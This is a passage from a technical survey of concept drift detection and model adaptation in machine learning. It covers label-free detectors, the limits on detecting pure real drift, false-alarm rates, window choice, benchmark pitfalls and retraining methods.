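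In 2019, Gözüaçık and colleagues published the Discriminative Drift Detector (D3), which trains a classifier to tell the newest cases in a window from the older ones. The classifier's training targets, 0 for older cases and 1 for the newest, record only when each case arrived, so D3 needs no outcome labels. D3 then computes the classifier's AUC, the probability that it gives a random new case a higher score than a random old one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. If the AUC exceeds a preset threshold, D3 signals drift and drops the old cases.

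This is close to a direct test for drift under Hinder and colleagues' definition, which requires that the data carry information about when they arose. But the result depends on the classifier. A linear classifier would score 0.5 on the two features that switch from agreement to disagreement, because no weighted sum of them separates the old cases from the new.

Operators can apply any of these tests to the model's outputs instead of its inputs. A model with hundreds of features may produce a single risk score, which is much easier to monitor. Monitoring outputs also avoids alarms caused by changes in features that the model ignores.

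### Why pure real drift is invisible

All of these methods fail when p(y|x) changes and p(x) does not. The proof is short and covers every possible detector of this kind. Let a detector collect n inputs, compute any statistic T from them, and signal when T exceeds a threshold c. The distribution of T depends only on the distribution of the inputs. If that distribution is the same before and after the change, then

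$$P(T>c\mid\text{real drift})=P(T>c\mid\text{no change})=\alpha$$

The probability of detecting the drift equals the false-alarm rate α. A detector that raises false alarms in 1% of tests will also signal in only 1% of tests after the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed completely. Lowering the threshold raises both probabilities by the same amount. More data or a better statistic cannot help, because the equation holds for every sample size n and every statistic T.

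Monitoring the model's outputs has the same problem. A fixed model computes its predictions and confidence scores from x alone, so any statistic based on them is a function of the inputs. The same is true of disagreement between two fixed models. Solozobov states the general argument but also calls disagreement between models the most promising sign of an attack that leaves the input distribution intact. By his own argument, disagreement cannot reveal such an attack unless one of the models has learned from labels from after the attack.

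The proof has two conditions. First, the inputs must be unchanged as a whole sequence, not only case by case. If fraudsters make the same kinds of payment as before but in quicker bursts, a detector that uses timing could detect the change. Second, the detector must have no other information about outcomes. Customer complaints and decisions that staff overrule are partial labels, so the proof does not cover a monitor that uses them.

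A detector that sees no labels can miss a change that makes every prediction wrong. Suppose x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the true label is 1 whenever x is above 0.5, and a model has learned this rule perfectly. If the rule reverses, so that the label is 1 whenever x is below 0.5, the model's error rate goes from 0% to 100%. The inputs are still uniform, half the predictions are still 1, and the model gives each input the same confidence score as before. Half the true labels are also still 1, so even a monthly total of outcomes would look normal. A single labelled case would reveal the change, because the model had never been wrong before.

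### Experiments on the blind spot

Solozobov checked the argument on 1.37 million loans that the American lender Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. He trained a logistic regression on the 2008 loans, then ran four monitors that used no labels on each later year, tracking the PSI of the features, the PSI of the model's scores, the uncertainty of its predictions and the distribution of its confidence. To simulate pure real drift, he flipped the repayment labels of 3% of loans in 2009, rising to 25% from 2013 on, and left the features unchanged. Flipping a random quarter of the labels would raise a 20% error rate to 35%. All four monitors gave exactly the same readings in all ten years as they had on the original data.

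In another comparison, Solozobov added noise to three features, with and without flipping up to 20% of the labels, and again the flips did not change any monitor's reading. He reports the same pattern in a companion study of 590,540 online transactions. These results are not independent evidence for the theory, because a program that never reads the labels cannot respond when they change. Solozobov calls the result a "structural verification". It confirms that no labels leaked into the monitors, but it does not show how often real drift leaves the inputs unchanged in practice.

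The original loan data are more informative about daily use. Without artificial drift, the feature PSI exceeded 0.5 in every year from 2009, and all four monitors were above their thresholds from 2012 on. The combined alert score was then at its maximum, so further damage could not raise it. Solozobov could still see the effect of the added noise by comparing each reading with the reading on clean data, but an operator has no clean copy of the stream.

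Two of the monitors moved in the wrong direction. In 2013 the noise made the predictions look less uncertain (0.736 on the monitor's scale, against 0.765) and brought the distribution of confidence closer to its 2008 form. This is probably because noise creates more extreme inputs, for which a logistic regression gives its most confident scores. An operator who took high confidence as a sign that the model was working well would have been misled.

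According to Solozobov, a 2024 benchmark by Lukats and colleagues confirmed that fully unsupervised detectors cannot detect a change in p(y|x) unless p(x) changes too. Szabadváry (2026) describes a related failure, "conformal blindness", in conformal tests, which give each new case a p-value for how strange it looks beside earlier ones. While the data are stable, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test signals a change when they no longer are. In Solozobov's summary, conformal blindness occurs when the relationship between inputs and outcome changes but the distribution of the inputs does not.

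Reducing a case to one strangeness score can hide a change even when the score uses labels. Suppose the score is the size of a forecast's error. If forecasts go from 2 units too low to 2 units too high, every score stays at 2 and the p-values remain evenly distributed.

### Drift that leaves a trace in the inputs

Defenders of detectors that use no labels can accept the proof but argue that it covers a special case. Yu and colleagues say that real drift typically comes with input drift, as when a fraudster's new trick also changes how the payments look. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues object in *Time to Retrain?* (2024) that nothing guarantees this. The dispute is about how often the two occur together in real data streams, and it is hard to settle because, as Lu and colleagues pointed out, there is no comprehensive record of real drift. Several methods assume that drift shows up in unlabelled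 data and try to pick out the changes that matter for the model.

Margin density, the basis of a detector called MD3, is the share of cases about which the classifier is uncertain. Sethi and Kantardzic define it most simply for a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary w·x + b = 0 and a margin on either side:

$$\mathrm{MD}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\,|w\cdot x_i+b|\le 1\,\right]$$

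For classifiers without a margin, they train 20 decision trees, each on a random half of the features. They count a case as uncertain if the trees' average probability for either class is between 25% and 75%. MD3 keeps a moving average of the density and flags possible drift when it moves more than a set number of standard deviations in either direction (two in their experiments). It then requests a batch of labels and retrains the model only if accuracy has fallen.

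The method assumes that the classifier spreads its weight over many features and that harmful drift affects only some of them. The affected features then point to one class and the unaffected features to the other, which pushes cases into the uncertain region. Sethi and Kantardzic simulated four shifts to see when this happens. For the support vector machine, they compared margin density with the Hellinger distance, which measures how much the old and new feature histograms differ. The distance here runs from 0 for identical data to 1 for no overlap.

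| Simulated shift | Rise in error rate | Change in margin density | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature drifts across the boundary | 19 points | +0.43 | 0.33 |
| Cases move away from the boundary | none | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| Cases move toward the boundary | 5 points | +0.42 | 0.58 |
| All features drift at once | 50 points | −0.05 | 0.69 |

Margin density raised no false alarm for the harmless shift, which had the same Hellinger distance as a harmful one. But it barely changed when the error rate rose by 50 points, because the cases fell far from the boundary, where the classifier was confident and wrong. An ordinary distribution test would have caught this shift, the most damaging of the four, because the inputs had changed a great deal. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such shifts rare in practice and leave them to detectors of novel data. Margin density is also a poor measure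 of the amount of harm, since it rose almost equally for error increases of 5 and 19 points.

On four security datasets covering spam, phishing and network intrusion, MD3 was nearly as accurate as a detector that received every label. Its average accuracy was 1.3 points lower with the support vector machine and 0.9 points lower with the trees, and it requested labels for only 5% to 19% of each stream. A logistic regression designed to use few features violated the method's assumption. With that model, MD3 detected no drift in the phishing data, and accuracy was 86.9%, the same as for a model that was never updated.

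Sethi and Kantardzic also created artificial drift in six other datasets by shuffling feature values within one class. When they shuffled the most informative quarter of the features, MD3 detected the change every time. When they shuffled the least informative quarter, MD3 raised no alarms, while the Hellinger detector raised at least one on each dataset. MD3 therefore handled irrelevant input drift well, but every artificial change altered the features. The tests left out the case in the impossibility argument, where the relationship between features and labels changes but the distribution of the features does not.

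STUDD (Student-Teacher approach for Unsupervised Drift Detection) detects drift without labels by comparing the deployed model, the teacher, with a second model, the student. Cerqueira and colleagues train the student on the same inputs, with the teacher's predictions as labels, so that it learns to imitate the teacher. They then feed the disagreements between the two models into a Page-Hinkley test as though they were errors. When the test raises an alarm, they request labels and retrain both models on them.

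The method also assumes that drift disturbs the agreement between student and teacher, which Cerqueira and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. This is plausible when new cases fall in regions where the student had few examples to imitate. But if p(x) stays the same, so does the average rate of disagreement. In the example of the reversed rule, a student that imitated the teacher perfectly would still agree with it even though the teacher was wrong every time.

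STUDD's results on 19 data streams were mixed. On a stream of insect recordings with abrupt drift, STUDD and a detector that received all the labels both scored 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of accuracy on which 0 means no better than chance. A model without updates scored 0.56. On bicycle rentals, STUDD never signalled drift and scored 0.02, against 0.31 for the detector with all the labels. Across all streams, STUDD used the fewest labels of the four methods that detect drift without them, but it had the worst average rank for accuracy.

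The most accurate of the four unlabelled methods ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on every feature. On 11 of the 19 streams it used the same share of labels as a model retrained on a fixed schedule, so its alarms amounted to little more than scheduled retraining. Scheduled retraining had the best average rank of all ten methods, but it required labels for nearly all the data.

### Buying a few labels

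Some methods are designed to use very few labels, but they all assume that somebody can supply one on request. A network engineer can look up whether a link was congested, and a reader can say whether a message was spam, but nobody can say today whether a borrower will repay a three-year loan.

Request-and-Reverify requests labels only after a test that doesn't use them signals possible drift. In one version, the first stage monitors the classifier's average uncertainty. If the average rises too far, the system requests labels for cases before and after the suspected change. The second stage trains one classifier on the earlier cases and tests it on the later ones, and trains another on the later cases and tests it on the earlier ones. It confirms the drift if either classifier does much worse than classifiers trained and tested on randomly shuffled cases. Another version runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov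 test on each feature, then uses the labels to test each feature jointly with the outcome.

The second stage can reject a false alarm but cannot detect a drift that the first stage missed. Yu and colleagues included a simulated stream, 4CR, in which p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same. Both versions of the two-stage detector found none of the changes and requested no labels. DDM and two other error-based detectors, which received every label, caught almost all of them. Few label requests can therefore mean that the stream is stable or that the system has missed a change that only labels would show.

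Where the inputs did change, the uncertainty version worked well. On the other seven simulated streams, it requested labels for 13% to 35% of the cases. It had a higher share of correct alarms than DDM, though it sometimes missed more changes. On a stream of newsgroup messages in which the reader's interests changed, it detected every change and reached 85% accuracy with 31% of the labels. The version that tested single features detected none, and its accuracy stayed at 57%. A fixed classifier's uncertainty depends only on its inputs, so the messages had presumably changed along with the reader's interests, in a way that the single-feature tests missed.

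CDSeer, which Pham and colleagues developed with the telecommunications company Ericsson, requests labels steadily, whether or not there are signs of a problem. It groups the latest 1,000 cases into clusters of similar inputs and has an expert label about one case per cluster. It stores the 15 newest labels and spreads them to similar unlabelled cases. A second model, the inspector, learns from the resulting labelled data. A Page-Hinkley test tracks how often the inspector's predictions differ from the deployed model's.

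CDSeer resembles STUDD, but its inspector learns from fresh outcomes, while STUDD's student learns from the old model's predictions. After a change in p(y|x), the new labels differ from the deployed model's predictions, so the disagreement rate can rise even if the inputs look the same. The impossibility argument therefore doesn't apply to CDSeer, which relies instead on the assumption that cases in the same cluster usually share a label.

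Pham and colleagues tested CDSeer on three streams whose inputs did not drift, each with two changes in p(y|x). In the Sine stream, the first change reverses every label, much as in the uniform example. The table shows the share of real changes that each detector found and the share of its alarms that were correct. The figures for CDSeer are averages over five runs.

| Stream | CDSeer: changes found | CDSeer: alarms correct | Page-Hinkley with all labels: changes found | Page-Hinkley with all labels: alarms correct |
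|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router congestion | 100% | 71% | 50% | 100% |
| SEA (simulated) | 80% | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| Sine (simulated) | 80% | 48% | 50% | 100% |

CDSeer used labels for only 0.6% of the cases, or about 280 labels for a month of router data. Its results are the clearest evidence that a few labels can reveal drift that leaves no trace in the inputs. This evidence is limited because it covers only six changes, and neither the program nor the router data are public. The detections also did not always help the model. On SEA, retraining after CDSeer's alarms gave slightly lower accuracy (95.6%) than never updating the model (95.9%).

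The cluster assumption is weakest when someone is trying to blend in. If a fraudster's payments closely resemble those of honest customers, both fall into the same cluster, and one honest customer's label can spread to the fraudulent payments. Rare outcomes cause a similar problem. Congestion made up less than 4.1% of the router data, so a representative memory of 15 labels would contain, on average, fewer than one congested case.

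An operator who distrusts the clusters can instead label a random sample and run an ordinary error-based detector on it. This requires no assumption about which cases resemble each other, but it takes longer. In the earlier CUSUM example, detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20% took about 556 labelled cases. At a labelling rate of 0.6%, collecting that many labels takes about 93,000 cases. A payment system with 100,000 transactions a day would process them in less than a day, not counting the time needed to obtain the labels. A clinic with 20 diagnoses a week would need almost 90 years, so it has to confirm nearly every diagnosis to have any chance of detecting the change.

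## How far a drift alarm can be trusted

When nothing has changed, a test at the 1% level still raises a false alarm once in every 100 uses, on average. Monitoring systems often run one such test per feature per day. With 50 independent features, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{50}\approx 0.39$$

which amounts to about 12 days in a 30-day month. If the features are correlated, the alarms bunch together on fewer days, but they still average one every two days.

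The chance that an alarm reflects a real change also depends on how often real changes occur. Suppose there is one real change in 100 days and the monitor is certain to catch it. Staff would face about 39 days with only false alarms and one day with a real one, so anyone investigating an alarm would have about a 1 in 40 chance of finding a real change.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. At 0.02% per feature, the daily chance of a false alarm falls to just under 1%, and about half the alarms in the example would be real if the monitor still caught the change. But the correction makes changes harder to catch. For a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with 1,000 cases in each sample, it raises the gap needed for an alarm from 7.3 to 9.6 percentage points. It also covers only one day's tests, so the monitor would still have three or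 four false alarms a year. Sequential tests are designed to control false alarms over a whole period of monitoring.

The correction also does little about trivial differences, which become statistically significant in very large samples. With a million cases in each sample, the corrected threshold is a gap of only 0.3 points.

### Thirty days without drift

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated daily monitoring with the Adult Income data, a standard set of about 30,000 census records with 14 features. On each of 30 simulated days, he drew a random batch from the reference data, so any alarm was false. In a second experiment, he gradually raised the ages in the batches by 5 to 20 years over ten days. He repeated each run with five random seeds.

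He compared PSI, Kolmogorov-Smirnov, MMD, least-squares density difference (LSDD) and adversarial validation. LSDD estimates the difference between two distributions directly. Adversarial validation works much like D3 and signals drift when its classifier's AUC reaches 0.6. PSI used its usual threshold of 0.2, and Kolmogorov-Smirnov, MMD and LSDD used a 5% significance level. The detection figures below are for batches of 200.

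| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 200 | Drift days detected, 5-year shift | Drift days detected, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |

The PSI result is the most convincing. PSI raised an alarm every day with batches of 50 and never with batches of 300 or more. The 0.2 rule does not account for batch size. With ten bands and a very large reference sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18 for batches of 50 but only 0.045 for batches of 200.

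A low false-alarm rate is not enough to recommend a detector. MMD, for example, raised almost no alarms when there was no drift, but it also raised none when everyone in the data became 20 years older. Singh attributes this to the default kernel settings.

The other false-alarm figures are harder to accept because they are so low. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level should produce at least one false alarm on about 15 days in 30, and a single test should produce one on about 1.5 days. But the Kolmogorov-Smirnov detector and MMD, which runs only one test a day, both averaged between 0 and 0.4 days with a false alarm at every batch size. Something in the set-up made these tests much stricter than their nominal level, so the study does not measure how fast false alarms build up across features.

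Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but his tables give identical counts with and without it for all three statistical tests at all ten batch sizes. He gives the wrong corrected significance level, 0.007 instead of 0.0036 (0.05 divided by 14).

### The window dilemma

Even when the false-alarm rate is known, an alarm applies only to the samples that the detector compared. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that the choice of samples affects what looks like drift. A detector compares one stretch of data representing the past with another representing the present. To choose these stretches well, its designer would need to know when and how fast the process changed, which the detector is supposed to find out.

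Their example is a single normally distributed variable with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. The aim is to compare the distribution at the start with the distribution at the end. Cutting the window in the middle gives an older half with an average of about 2.5 and a newer half with an average of about 7.5. Each half mixes many distributions, so its standard deviation is about 1.8 instead of 1. Cutting at step 90 gives a newer part that closely resembles the present, with an average of 9.5, but the older part then mixes distributions with means from 0 to 9.

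When the mean rises at a steady rate, the averages on either side of the cut differ by half the total rise, here 5, wherever the cut falls, so moving the cut cannot recover the true change in the mean. Window length matters more. With one case per step, the halves of a window of the latest 20 steps differ by 1, about two standard errors, and a cautious detector would usually not raise an alarm. The halves of the 100-step window differ by about 14 standard errors. The same stream can therefore look stable or drifting depending on the window length, which most detectors leave the user to set.

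Sudden drift is easier to detect because a cut at the right moment cleanly separates the old distribution from the new one, and ADWIN tries many cuts to find it. When data follows a regular cycle, the result depends on which periods are compared. A shop that compares each day's customers with the previous day's will find a change every weekend, while one that compares whole weeks may find none. Both comparisons are correct, so the shop has to decide which one matters.

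Despite the dilemma, an alarm from a properly calibrated test is still evidence that something changed, because the test's false-alarm rate on stable data is the same wherever the preset cut between the older and newer samples falls. But the window obscures how large the change was, when it began and whether the newer sample still represents the present. It also determines which changes the detector will miss.

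Gower-Winter and colleagues' second argument for calling drift detection "ill-posed" is that nobody can usually check the answer. A detector gives a yes or no for each moment, like any classifier, but real streams have no record of when drift occurred. A paper in the *Proceedings of the IJCAI 2017 Workshop* (2017) tested four detectors on streams including Forest Covertype, which contains land records. On that stream, a detector called Seed reported between 824 and 989 drifts depending on its confidence setting, and one called PRESS reported 864 at every setting. Without the true positions, the researchers could report only how many alarms there were, not whether any were right.

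*Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) takes 2 May 1997 as a known date of change in the Electricity data, a widely used record of Australian power prices. ADWIN flagged the week containing that date with every classifier tested. This is encouraging, but a detector that signals often is likely to flag any given week, and one known date isn't enough to tell how many of the other alarms were false. On airline data, where the expected change fell on a Friday, detectors based on error rates did poorly.

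### Do detectors beat routine retraining?

Researchers who have no record of when drift occurred usually judge a detector by its effect on accuracy. They reset the model whenever the detector signals drift, and credit the detector if predictions improve. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this affirming the consequent. Good detection may raise accuracy, but a reset can also raise it for other reasons, so an improvement does not prove that the detector works well.

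To see how much detectors contribute, the researchers ran 22 methods on 11 real or partly real streams of 1,600 to 581,012 cases. Every method predicted each case before receiving its label. The simplest learners were Naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class, and the Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as cases arrive. The researchers paired each with DDM, ADWIN, two versions of D3, and IBDD, which, like D3, doesn't need labels, and they reset the learner at every alarm. They also tried resetting on a fixed schedule, every 60 cases for most streams.

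The remaining methods included forests, which combine many decision trees. Adaptive Random Forest uses drift detectors to decide when to replace individual trees, while Aggregated Mondrian Forest learns continually without a detector. The researchers also tested two ordinary random forests without detectors, retraining both from scratch at fixed intervals, one on the latest batch alone and the other on all data so far. The interval was 50 cases for most streams and up to 5,000 for the largest.

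| Method | Drift detector | Median accuracy rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Random Forest | yes | 2 |
| Aggregated Mondrian Forest | no | 3 |
| Random forest retrained on all past data | no | 3 |
| Random forest retrained on the latest batch | no | 4 |
| Hoeffding tree, reset at alarms (five detectors) | yes | 9 to 12 |
| Hoeffding tree, reset on a schedule | no | 13 |
| Hoeffding tree, never reset | no | 13 |
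| Naive Bayes, reset at alarms (five detectors) | yes | 9 to 16 |
| Naive Bayes, reset on a schedule | no | 12 |
| Naive Bayes, never reset | no | 17 |

The kind of classifier made more difference than the presence of a detector, although the top method uses detectors. The retrained forests also differ from the Hoeffding trees in more than their lack of a detector, so comparing results for the same classifier isolates the detector's effect better. All five detectors gave the Hoeffding tree a slightly better median rank than scheduled resets did. With Naive Bayes, scheduled resets ranked above DDM, ADWIN and one version of D3, but below IBDD and the other version of D3.

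Scheduled resets failed badly on the two streams of insect recordings. On the stream with abrupt drift, a Hoeffding tree scored 61.3% with ADWIN and 40.0% with scheduled resets. Sixty cases are probably too few to learn six classes from 33 features, so frequent resets did more damage than keeping old data.

In the main comparison, the two online forests had the advantage of updating after every case. When Gower-Winter and colleagues made them update as rarely as the two retrained forests, a retrained forest was the most accurate of the four on each of the 11 streams. Its lead was under one percentage point on three streams. Adaptive Random Forest's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.7% on Forest Covertype, where it now updated only every 5,000 cases. The forest retrained on all past data led on eight streams and the one retrained on the latest batch led on three, so an operator would have to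 choose between them in advance.

*Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) compares single trees on 24 streams, which removes the advantage of forests. The best of the trees retrained every 50 cases on stored data ranked above all the trees that learned case by case, with or without detectors. Training on the latest 250 cases was often enough. The exceptions included Electricity and Forest Covertype, two of the streams researchers have used most to test drift methods. The study shares two authors and a data repository with the earlier study, so it is not an independent replication.

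Both experiments assume that the operator receives every label and can store old cases. They show that a detector is often a poor way to schedule retraining under those conditions. They don't test its use for warning staff or deciding when to pay for labels.

### Why frequent resets look like good detection

The Electricity stream shows that a gain in accuracy can be mistaken for successful drift detection. It has 45,312 half-hourly records, and the task is to predict whether the price will go up or down. In the experiment by Gower-Winter and colleagues, Naive Bayes scored 76.3% without resets and 82.4% with resets triggered by DDM. Resetting every 60 cases without a detector scored 86.3%, and repeating the last label scored 84.8%, both higher than with DDM.

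Repeating the last label works because rises and falls come in long runs. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, calculates that this method would score only 51% if each label were independent of the one before. She also imagines a classifier that ignores the inputs, predicts the most common label since its last reset, and is reset by alarms that fire at random. If the alarms never fire, the classifier always predicts "down" and scores 58%. If they fire after every case, it repeats the last label and scores 85%. Between these extremes, accuracy rises with the frequency of the alarms, although they contain no information about drift.

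By 2013 more than 40 drift experiments had used this dataset. Žliobaitė tested ten adaptive classifiers on it, and only two beat the last-label rule. Six of the 17 published results she collected also beat it, including one from a subset of the data. She recommends that researchers at least report this baseline.

Bifet (2017), in *Classifier Concept Drift Detection and the Illusion of Progress*, used this problem to criticize how researchers compare detectors in general. He showed that a "detector" that does not detect change can improve a classifier's accuracy, and he attributed this to the dependence between successive cases. According to a later summary by Komorniczak, rebuilding the classifier after a fixed number of cases worked better in his experiments than every real detector he tried. A new detector can therefore appear to be an advance only because it signals more often. Each signal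 resets the model, leaving it with only recent cases, and on a stream like Electricity those best predict the next one.

Runs of similar labels are not the only reason false alarms can accompany higher accuracy. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (Komorniczak, 2026) tested a detector that signalled at random on generated streams with known moments of drift. The classifier was rebuilt on current data at each alarm and stayed frozen in between. Higher accuracy was most clearly associated with fewer missed drifts, but it was also associated with more false alarms. When drift was gradual, several alarms during one transition could help the classifier while worsening the detector's score. The experiment tied the number of alarms to the number of real drifts, so it cannot fully separate their effects.

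A classifier's accuracy also doesn't always reflect good drift detection. In two of the seven types of artificial stream, the drifts barely affected the classifier, and its accuracy was almost unrelated to how well the detector found them.

### Scoring detectors against known changes

Gower-Winter and colleagues think drift detection currently serves the wrong purpose, and want methods that describe where and how the data changed, not only when. Another response is to keep the yes-or-no task of deciding whether drift has occurred, and test detectors on it properly.

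Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, propose a procedure for doing so. They first show how much existing results depend on the classifier whose errors the detector monitors. On one artificial stream with gradual drift, DDM averaged 238,456 cases between false alarms when it monitored Naive Bayes, but only 1,408 when it monitored a Hoeffding tree. By a common combined score, DDM was the best of three detectors with Naive Bayes and the worst with the Hoeffding tree.

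Their remedy is to give every detector the errors of the same simple classifier, Sliding Heatmap. It divides the input space into a grid, counts the classes in each cell over the latest W cases, and predicts the most common class in the cell where a new case falls. After a sudden drift, the next W cases replace all the old ones. The classifier therefore discards old data at a known rate and adapts in the same way for every detector.

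The procedure also needs a stream with marked drift points and a maximum delay, which Iovine and colleagues set equal to W. The first alarm within that delay after a drift counts as a true detection. Further alarms in the same interval are repeats and carry no penalty, while an alarm anywhere else is false. Three quantities then combine into one score between 0 and 1:

$$M_1=\mathrm{TDR}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FAR})\cdot\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{MTD}}{\text{maximum delay}}\right)$$

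TDR is the share of drifts detected, FAR is the share of alarms that are false, not counting repeats, and MTD is the average detection delay. A detector that finds 8 of 10 drifts, raises 2 false alarms and takes an average of 300 cases to detect a drift, with a maximum delay of 1,000, scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.45.

Iovine and colleagues applied this procedure to ten detectors at their default settings, using nine versions of the standard classifier and 16 streams. Gradual drift was generally harder to detect than abrupt drift. ADWIN found the largest share of drifts and was among the fastest, but also among the most prone to false alarms. Page-Hinkley and DDM raised fewer false alarms but responded more slowly. No detector was best on every measure. The researchers also report that published rankings can change substantially under their procedure.

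This improves on judging detectors by accuracy because it penalizes a detector that signals constantly for its false alarms. It solves the verification problem only where the drift points are known, which in this benchmark means artificial streams and insect recordings with annotated changes. A bank's live stream has no such annotations. Iovine and colleagues describe evaluating detectors as an open problem and do not present their framework as the final protocol.

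The score also depends on the choice of window. If the evaluator in the example doubles the maximum delay to 2,000 and the same alarms count as true and false, the score rises from 0.45 to 0.54 even though the detector is unchanged. The turnover of the standard classifier gives a reason to choose W when drift is sudden, but when drift is gradual, the evaluator must decide how long the transition lasts and when an alarm is too late.

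An operator also can't use the benchmark's FAR to predict how many false alarms to expect. Two false alarms and eight true ones give a FAR of 0.2 whether they occur over a thousand cases or a million. FAR also depends on how often the benchmark streams drift, so in a service where real changes are much rarer, a far larger share of the same detector's alarms would be false.

An operator can estimate the false-alarm rate without any record of drift by shuffling a stretch of past data. Shuffling removes the order in time, so every alarm on the shuffled data is false. It also breaks up natural runs of similar cases, so the live stream may produce more false alarms than the shuffled data. To estimate the chance of catching a real change, the operator has to insert artificial changes, and the estimate applies only to changes of that kind.

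## How models are adapted and what an update can break

Old data that contradict the current relationship between inputs and outcomes make a deployed model's predictions worse. An adaptation method therefore has to drop these data or reduce their influence, which researchers call forgetting. Methods differ in what they forget and how fast, and many of their failures come from forgetting information that was still useful.

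### Choosing the training data

The simplest method is to train the model on a sliding window, a fixed number of the latest labelled cases. If the window holds 1,000 cases, half of them are still outdated when 500 new labels have arrived after a sudden change. A shorter window drops outdated cases sooner but gives the model less to learn from while nothing is changing. Gama and colleagues add that windows can fail when a slow change lasts longer than the window.

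Age weighting keeps every case but gives a case that arrived j steps ago a weight of $e^{-\lambda j}$. With λ = 0.0001, the weights add up to about 10,000, so the model learns from the equivalent of 10,000 recent cases. A case from 50,000 steps ago still counts, but only 0.7% as much as a new one.

Full retraining replaces the current model with a new one fitted to the stored data. Incremental learning adjusts the current model after each new case. It needs little storage, but old patterns may fade only as new cases dilute them. Some neural networks have the opposite problem, called catastrophic forgetting, and lose old patterns completely when they learn new ones.

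Forgetting cases by age alone can discard too much, because a change often affects only some kinds of case. Gama and colleagues give the example of spammers who start using phrases such as "Facebook support", which used to appear in genuine mail, while most other mail is unaffected. Gower-Winter and Krempl therefore examine each region of the input space separately. Old cases remain useful where the relationship between input and label is stable. In an entirely new region, the model only has to learn the new cases, so old cases do damage only in regions where they contradict the new ones.

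Their "time neutralising tree" is a decision tree built on this idea. At each split, the training program checks whether arrival time separates the labels better than any input feature. If so, it filters out the older cases in that region whose labels differ from the recent ones, but keeps any earlier period whose labels match. The filtered cases stay in storage, so later retraining can use them again if the old conditions return.

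### Replacing part of a model or combining several

Hulten, Spencer and Domingos (2001) developed CVFDT, which replaces single branches of a decision tree. At every node, it keeps counts for the cases in a sliding window, adding each new case to the nodes it passes through and subtracting the case that leaves the window. If the counts no longer support the split at a node, CVFDT starts growing an alternative subtree there and swaps it in once it is more accurate on new cases than the old one. Hulten and colleagues report that CVFDT is about as accurate as relearning the tree from the whole window after every case, and that its computation per case does not grow with the window. But the swap depends on overall accuracy at that node, so a subtree that does better on common cases and worse on a rare, dangerous one can still replace the old subtree.

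Other methods combine several models, called experts, and let them vote. Kolter and Maloof (2007), in *Dynamic Weighted Majority*, describe one that starts with a single expert of weight 1 and repeats the same steps for each case:

1. Every expert predicts, and the class with the most total weight wins.
2. When the label arrives, the program multiplies the weight of each expert that was wrong by β, typically 0.5.
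3. It rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and removes experts whose weight is below a threshold θ, which was 0.01 in the main experiment.
4. If the combined prediction was wrong, it adds a new expert with weight 1.
5. It trains all the experts on the new case.

A live system has to vote before it applies the penalty, but the printed pseudo-code applies the penalty first, so the true label influences the prediction it is used to evaluate.

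When an expert is wrong seven times in a row while another is always right, its weight falls to 0.008 and the method removes it. This makes adaptation fast. On a small artificial stream whose rule changed twice, the method performed nearly as well as a learner that started over at each change. But the removed expert may have been the only one trained on some rare hazard, and the weights reflect only each expert's recent performance.

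Gomes, Bifet and colleagues (2017) introduced Adaptive Random Forest, which gives each tree its own drift detector. According to the documentation of scikit-multiflow, a software library for data streams, the trees differ because each learns from resampled cases and considers random subsets of the features. When a tree's detector issues a warning, a new tree starts training in the background, and a full alarm replaces the old tree with the new one. The other trees remain in use, so a false alarm does much less harm than it would if it reset the whole model.

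When conditions recur, an operator can store old models for reuse. Gama and colleagues describe a framework that stores a model for each set of conditions and uses incoming unlabelled cases to decide which one to reactivate. This works if the inputs reveal which conditions have returned. A hospital might store a model for each winter's flu season, but a new strain can produce familiar symptoms with a different risk of complications. The inputs would then match an old winter whose model no longer applies.

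### Schedules and alarms

Blind adaptation updates the model on a schedule or after every case, whether or not anything has changed. Informed adaptation updates it only when a detector signals a change. A blind method forgets old data at a constant rate, which is too slow after a sudden change and wasteful when the data are stable. An informed method can build up a long history while the data are stable and drop the old data after a change, but if the detector misses the change, the model stays as it was.

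The comparison on 11 streams showed that neither approach is always better. Both need labels, which is why Pham and colleagues call scheduled retraining and retraining on alarms from error-based detectors costly. An operator can combine the two by adding a slow schedule, so that the model does not go unchanged for years if the detector raises no alarms. The schedule then limits the age of the model, but the relationship it has learned can be older than the model if labels arrive late.

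### What theory guarantees

Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, asked how fast a rule can change before no learner can keep up. In their model, Δ is the largest probability that the rule's label for a random input changes from one case to the next. The learner predicts each label, then sees the correct one, and tries to keep its probability of a mistake below a target ε.

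A rough calculation shows the form of the answer. Suppose the learner uses the latest m cases, and d measures the complexity of the possible rules. Too few cases cause an error of about d/m, and outdated cases add about mΔ. The sum

$$\frac{d}{m}+m\Delta$$

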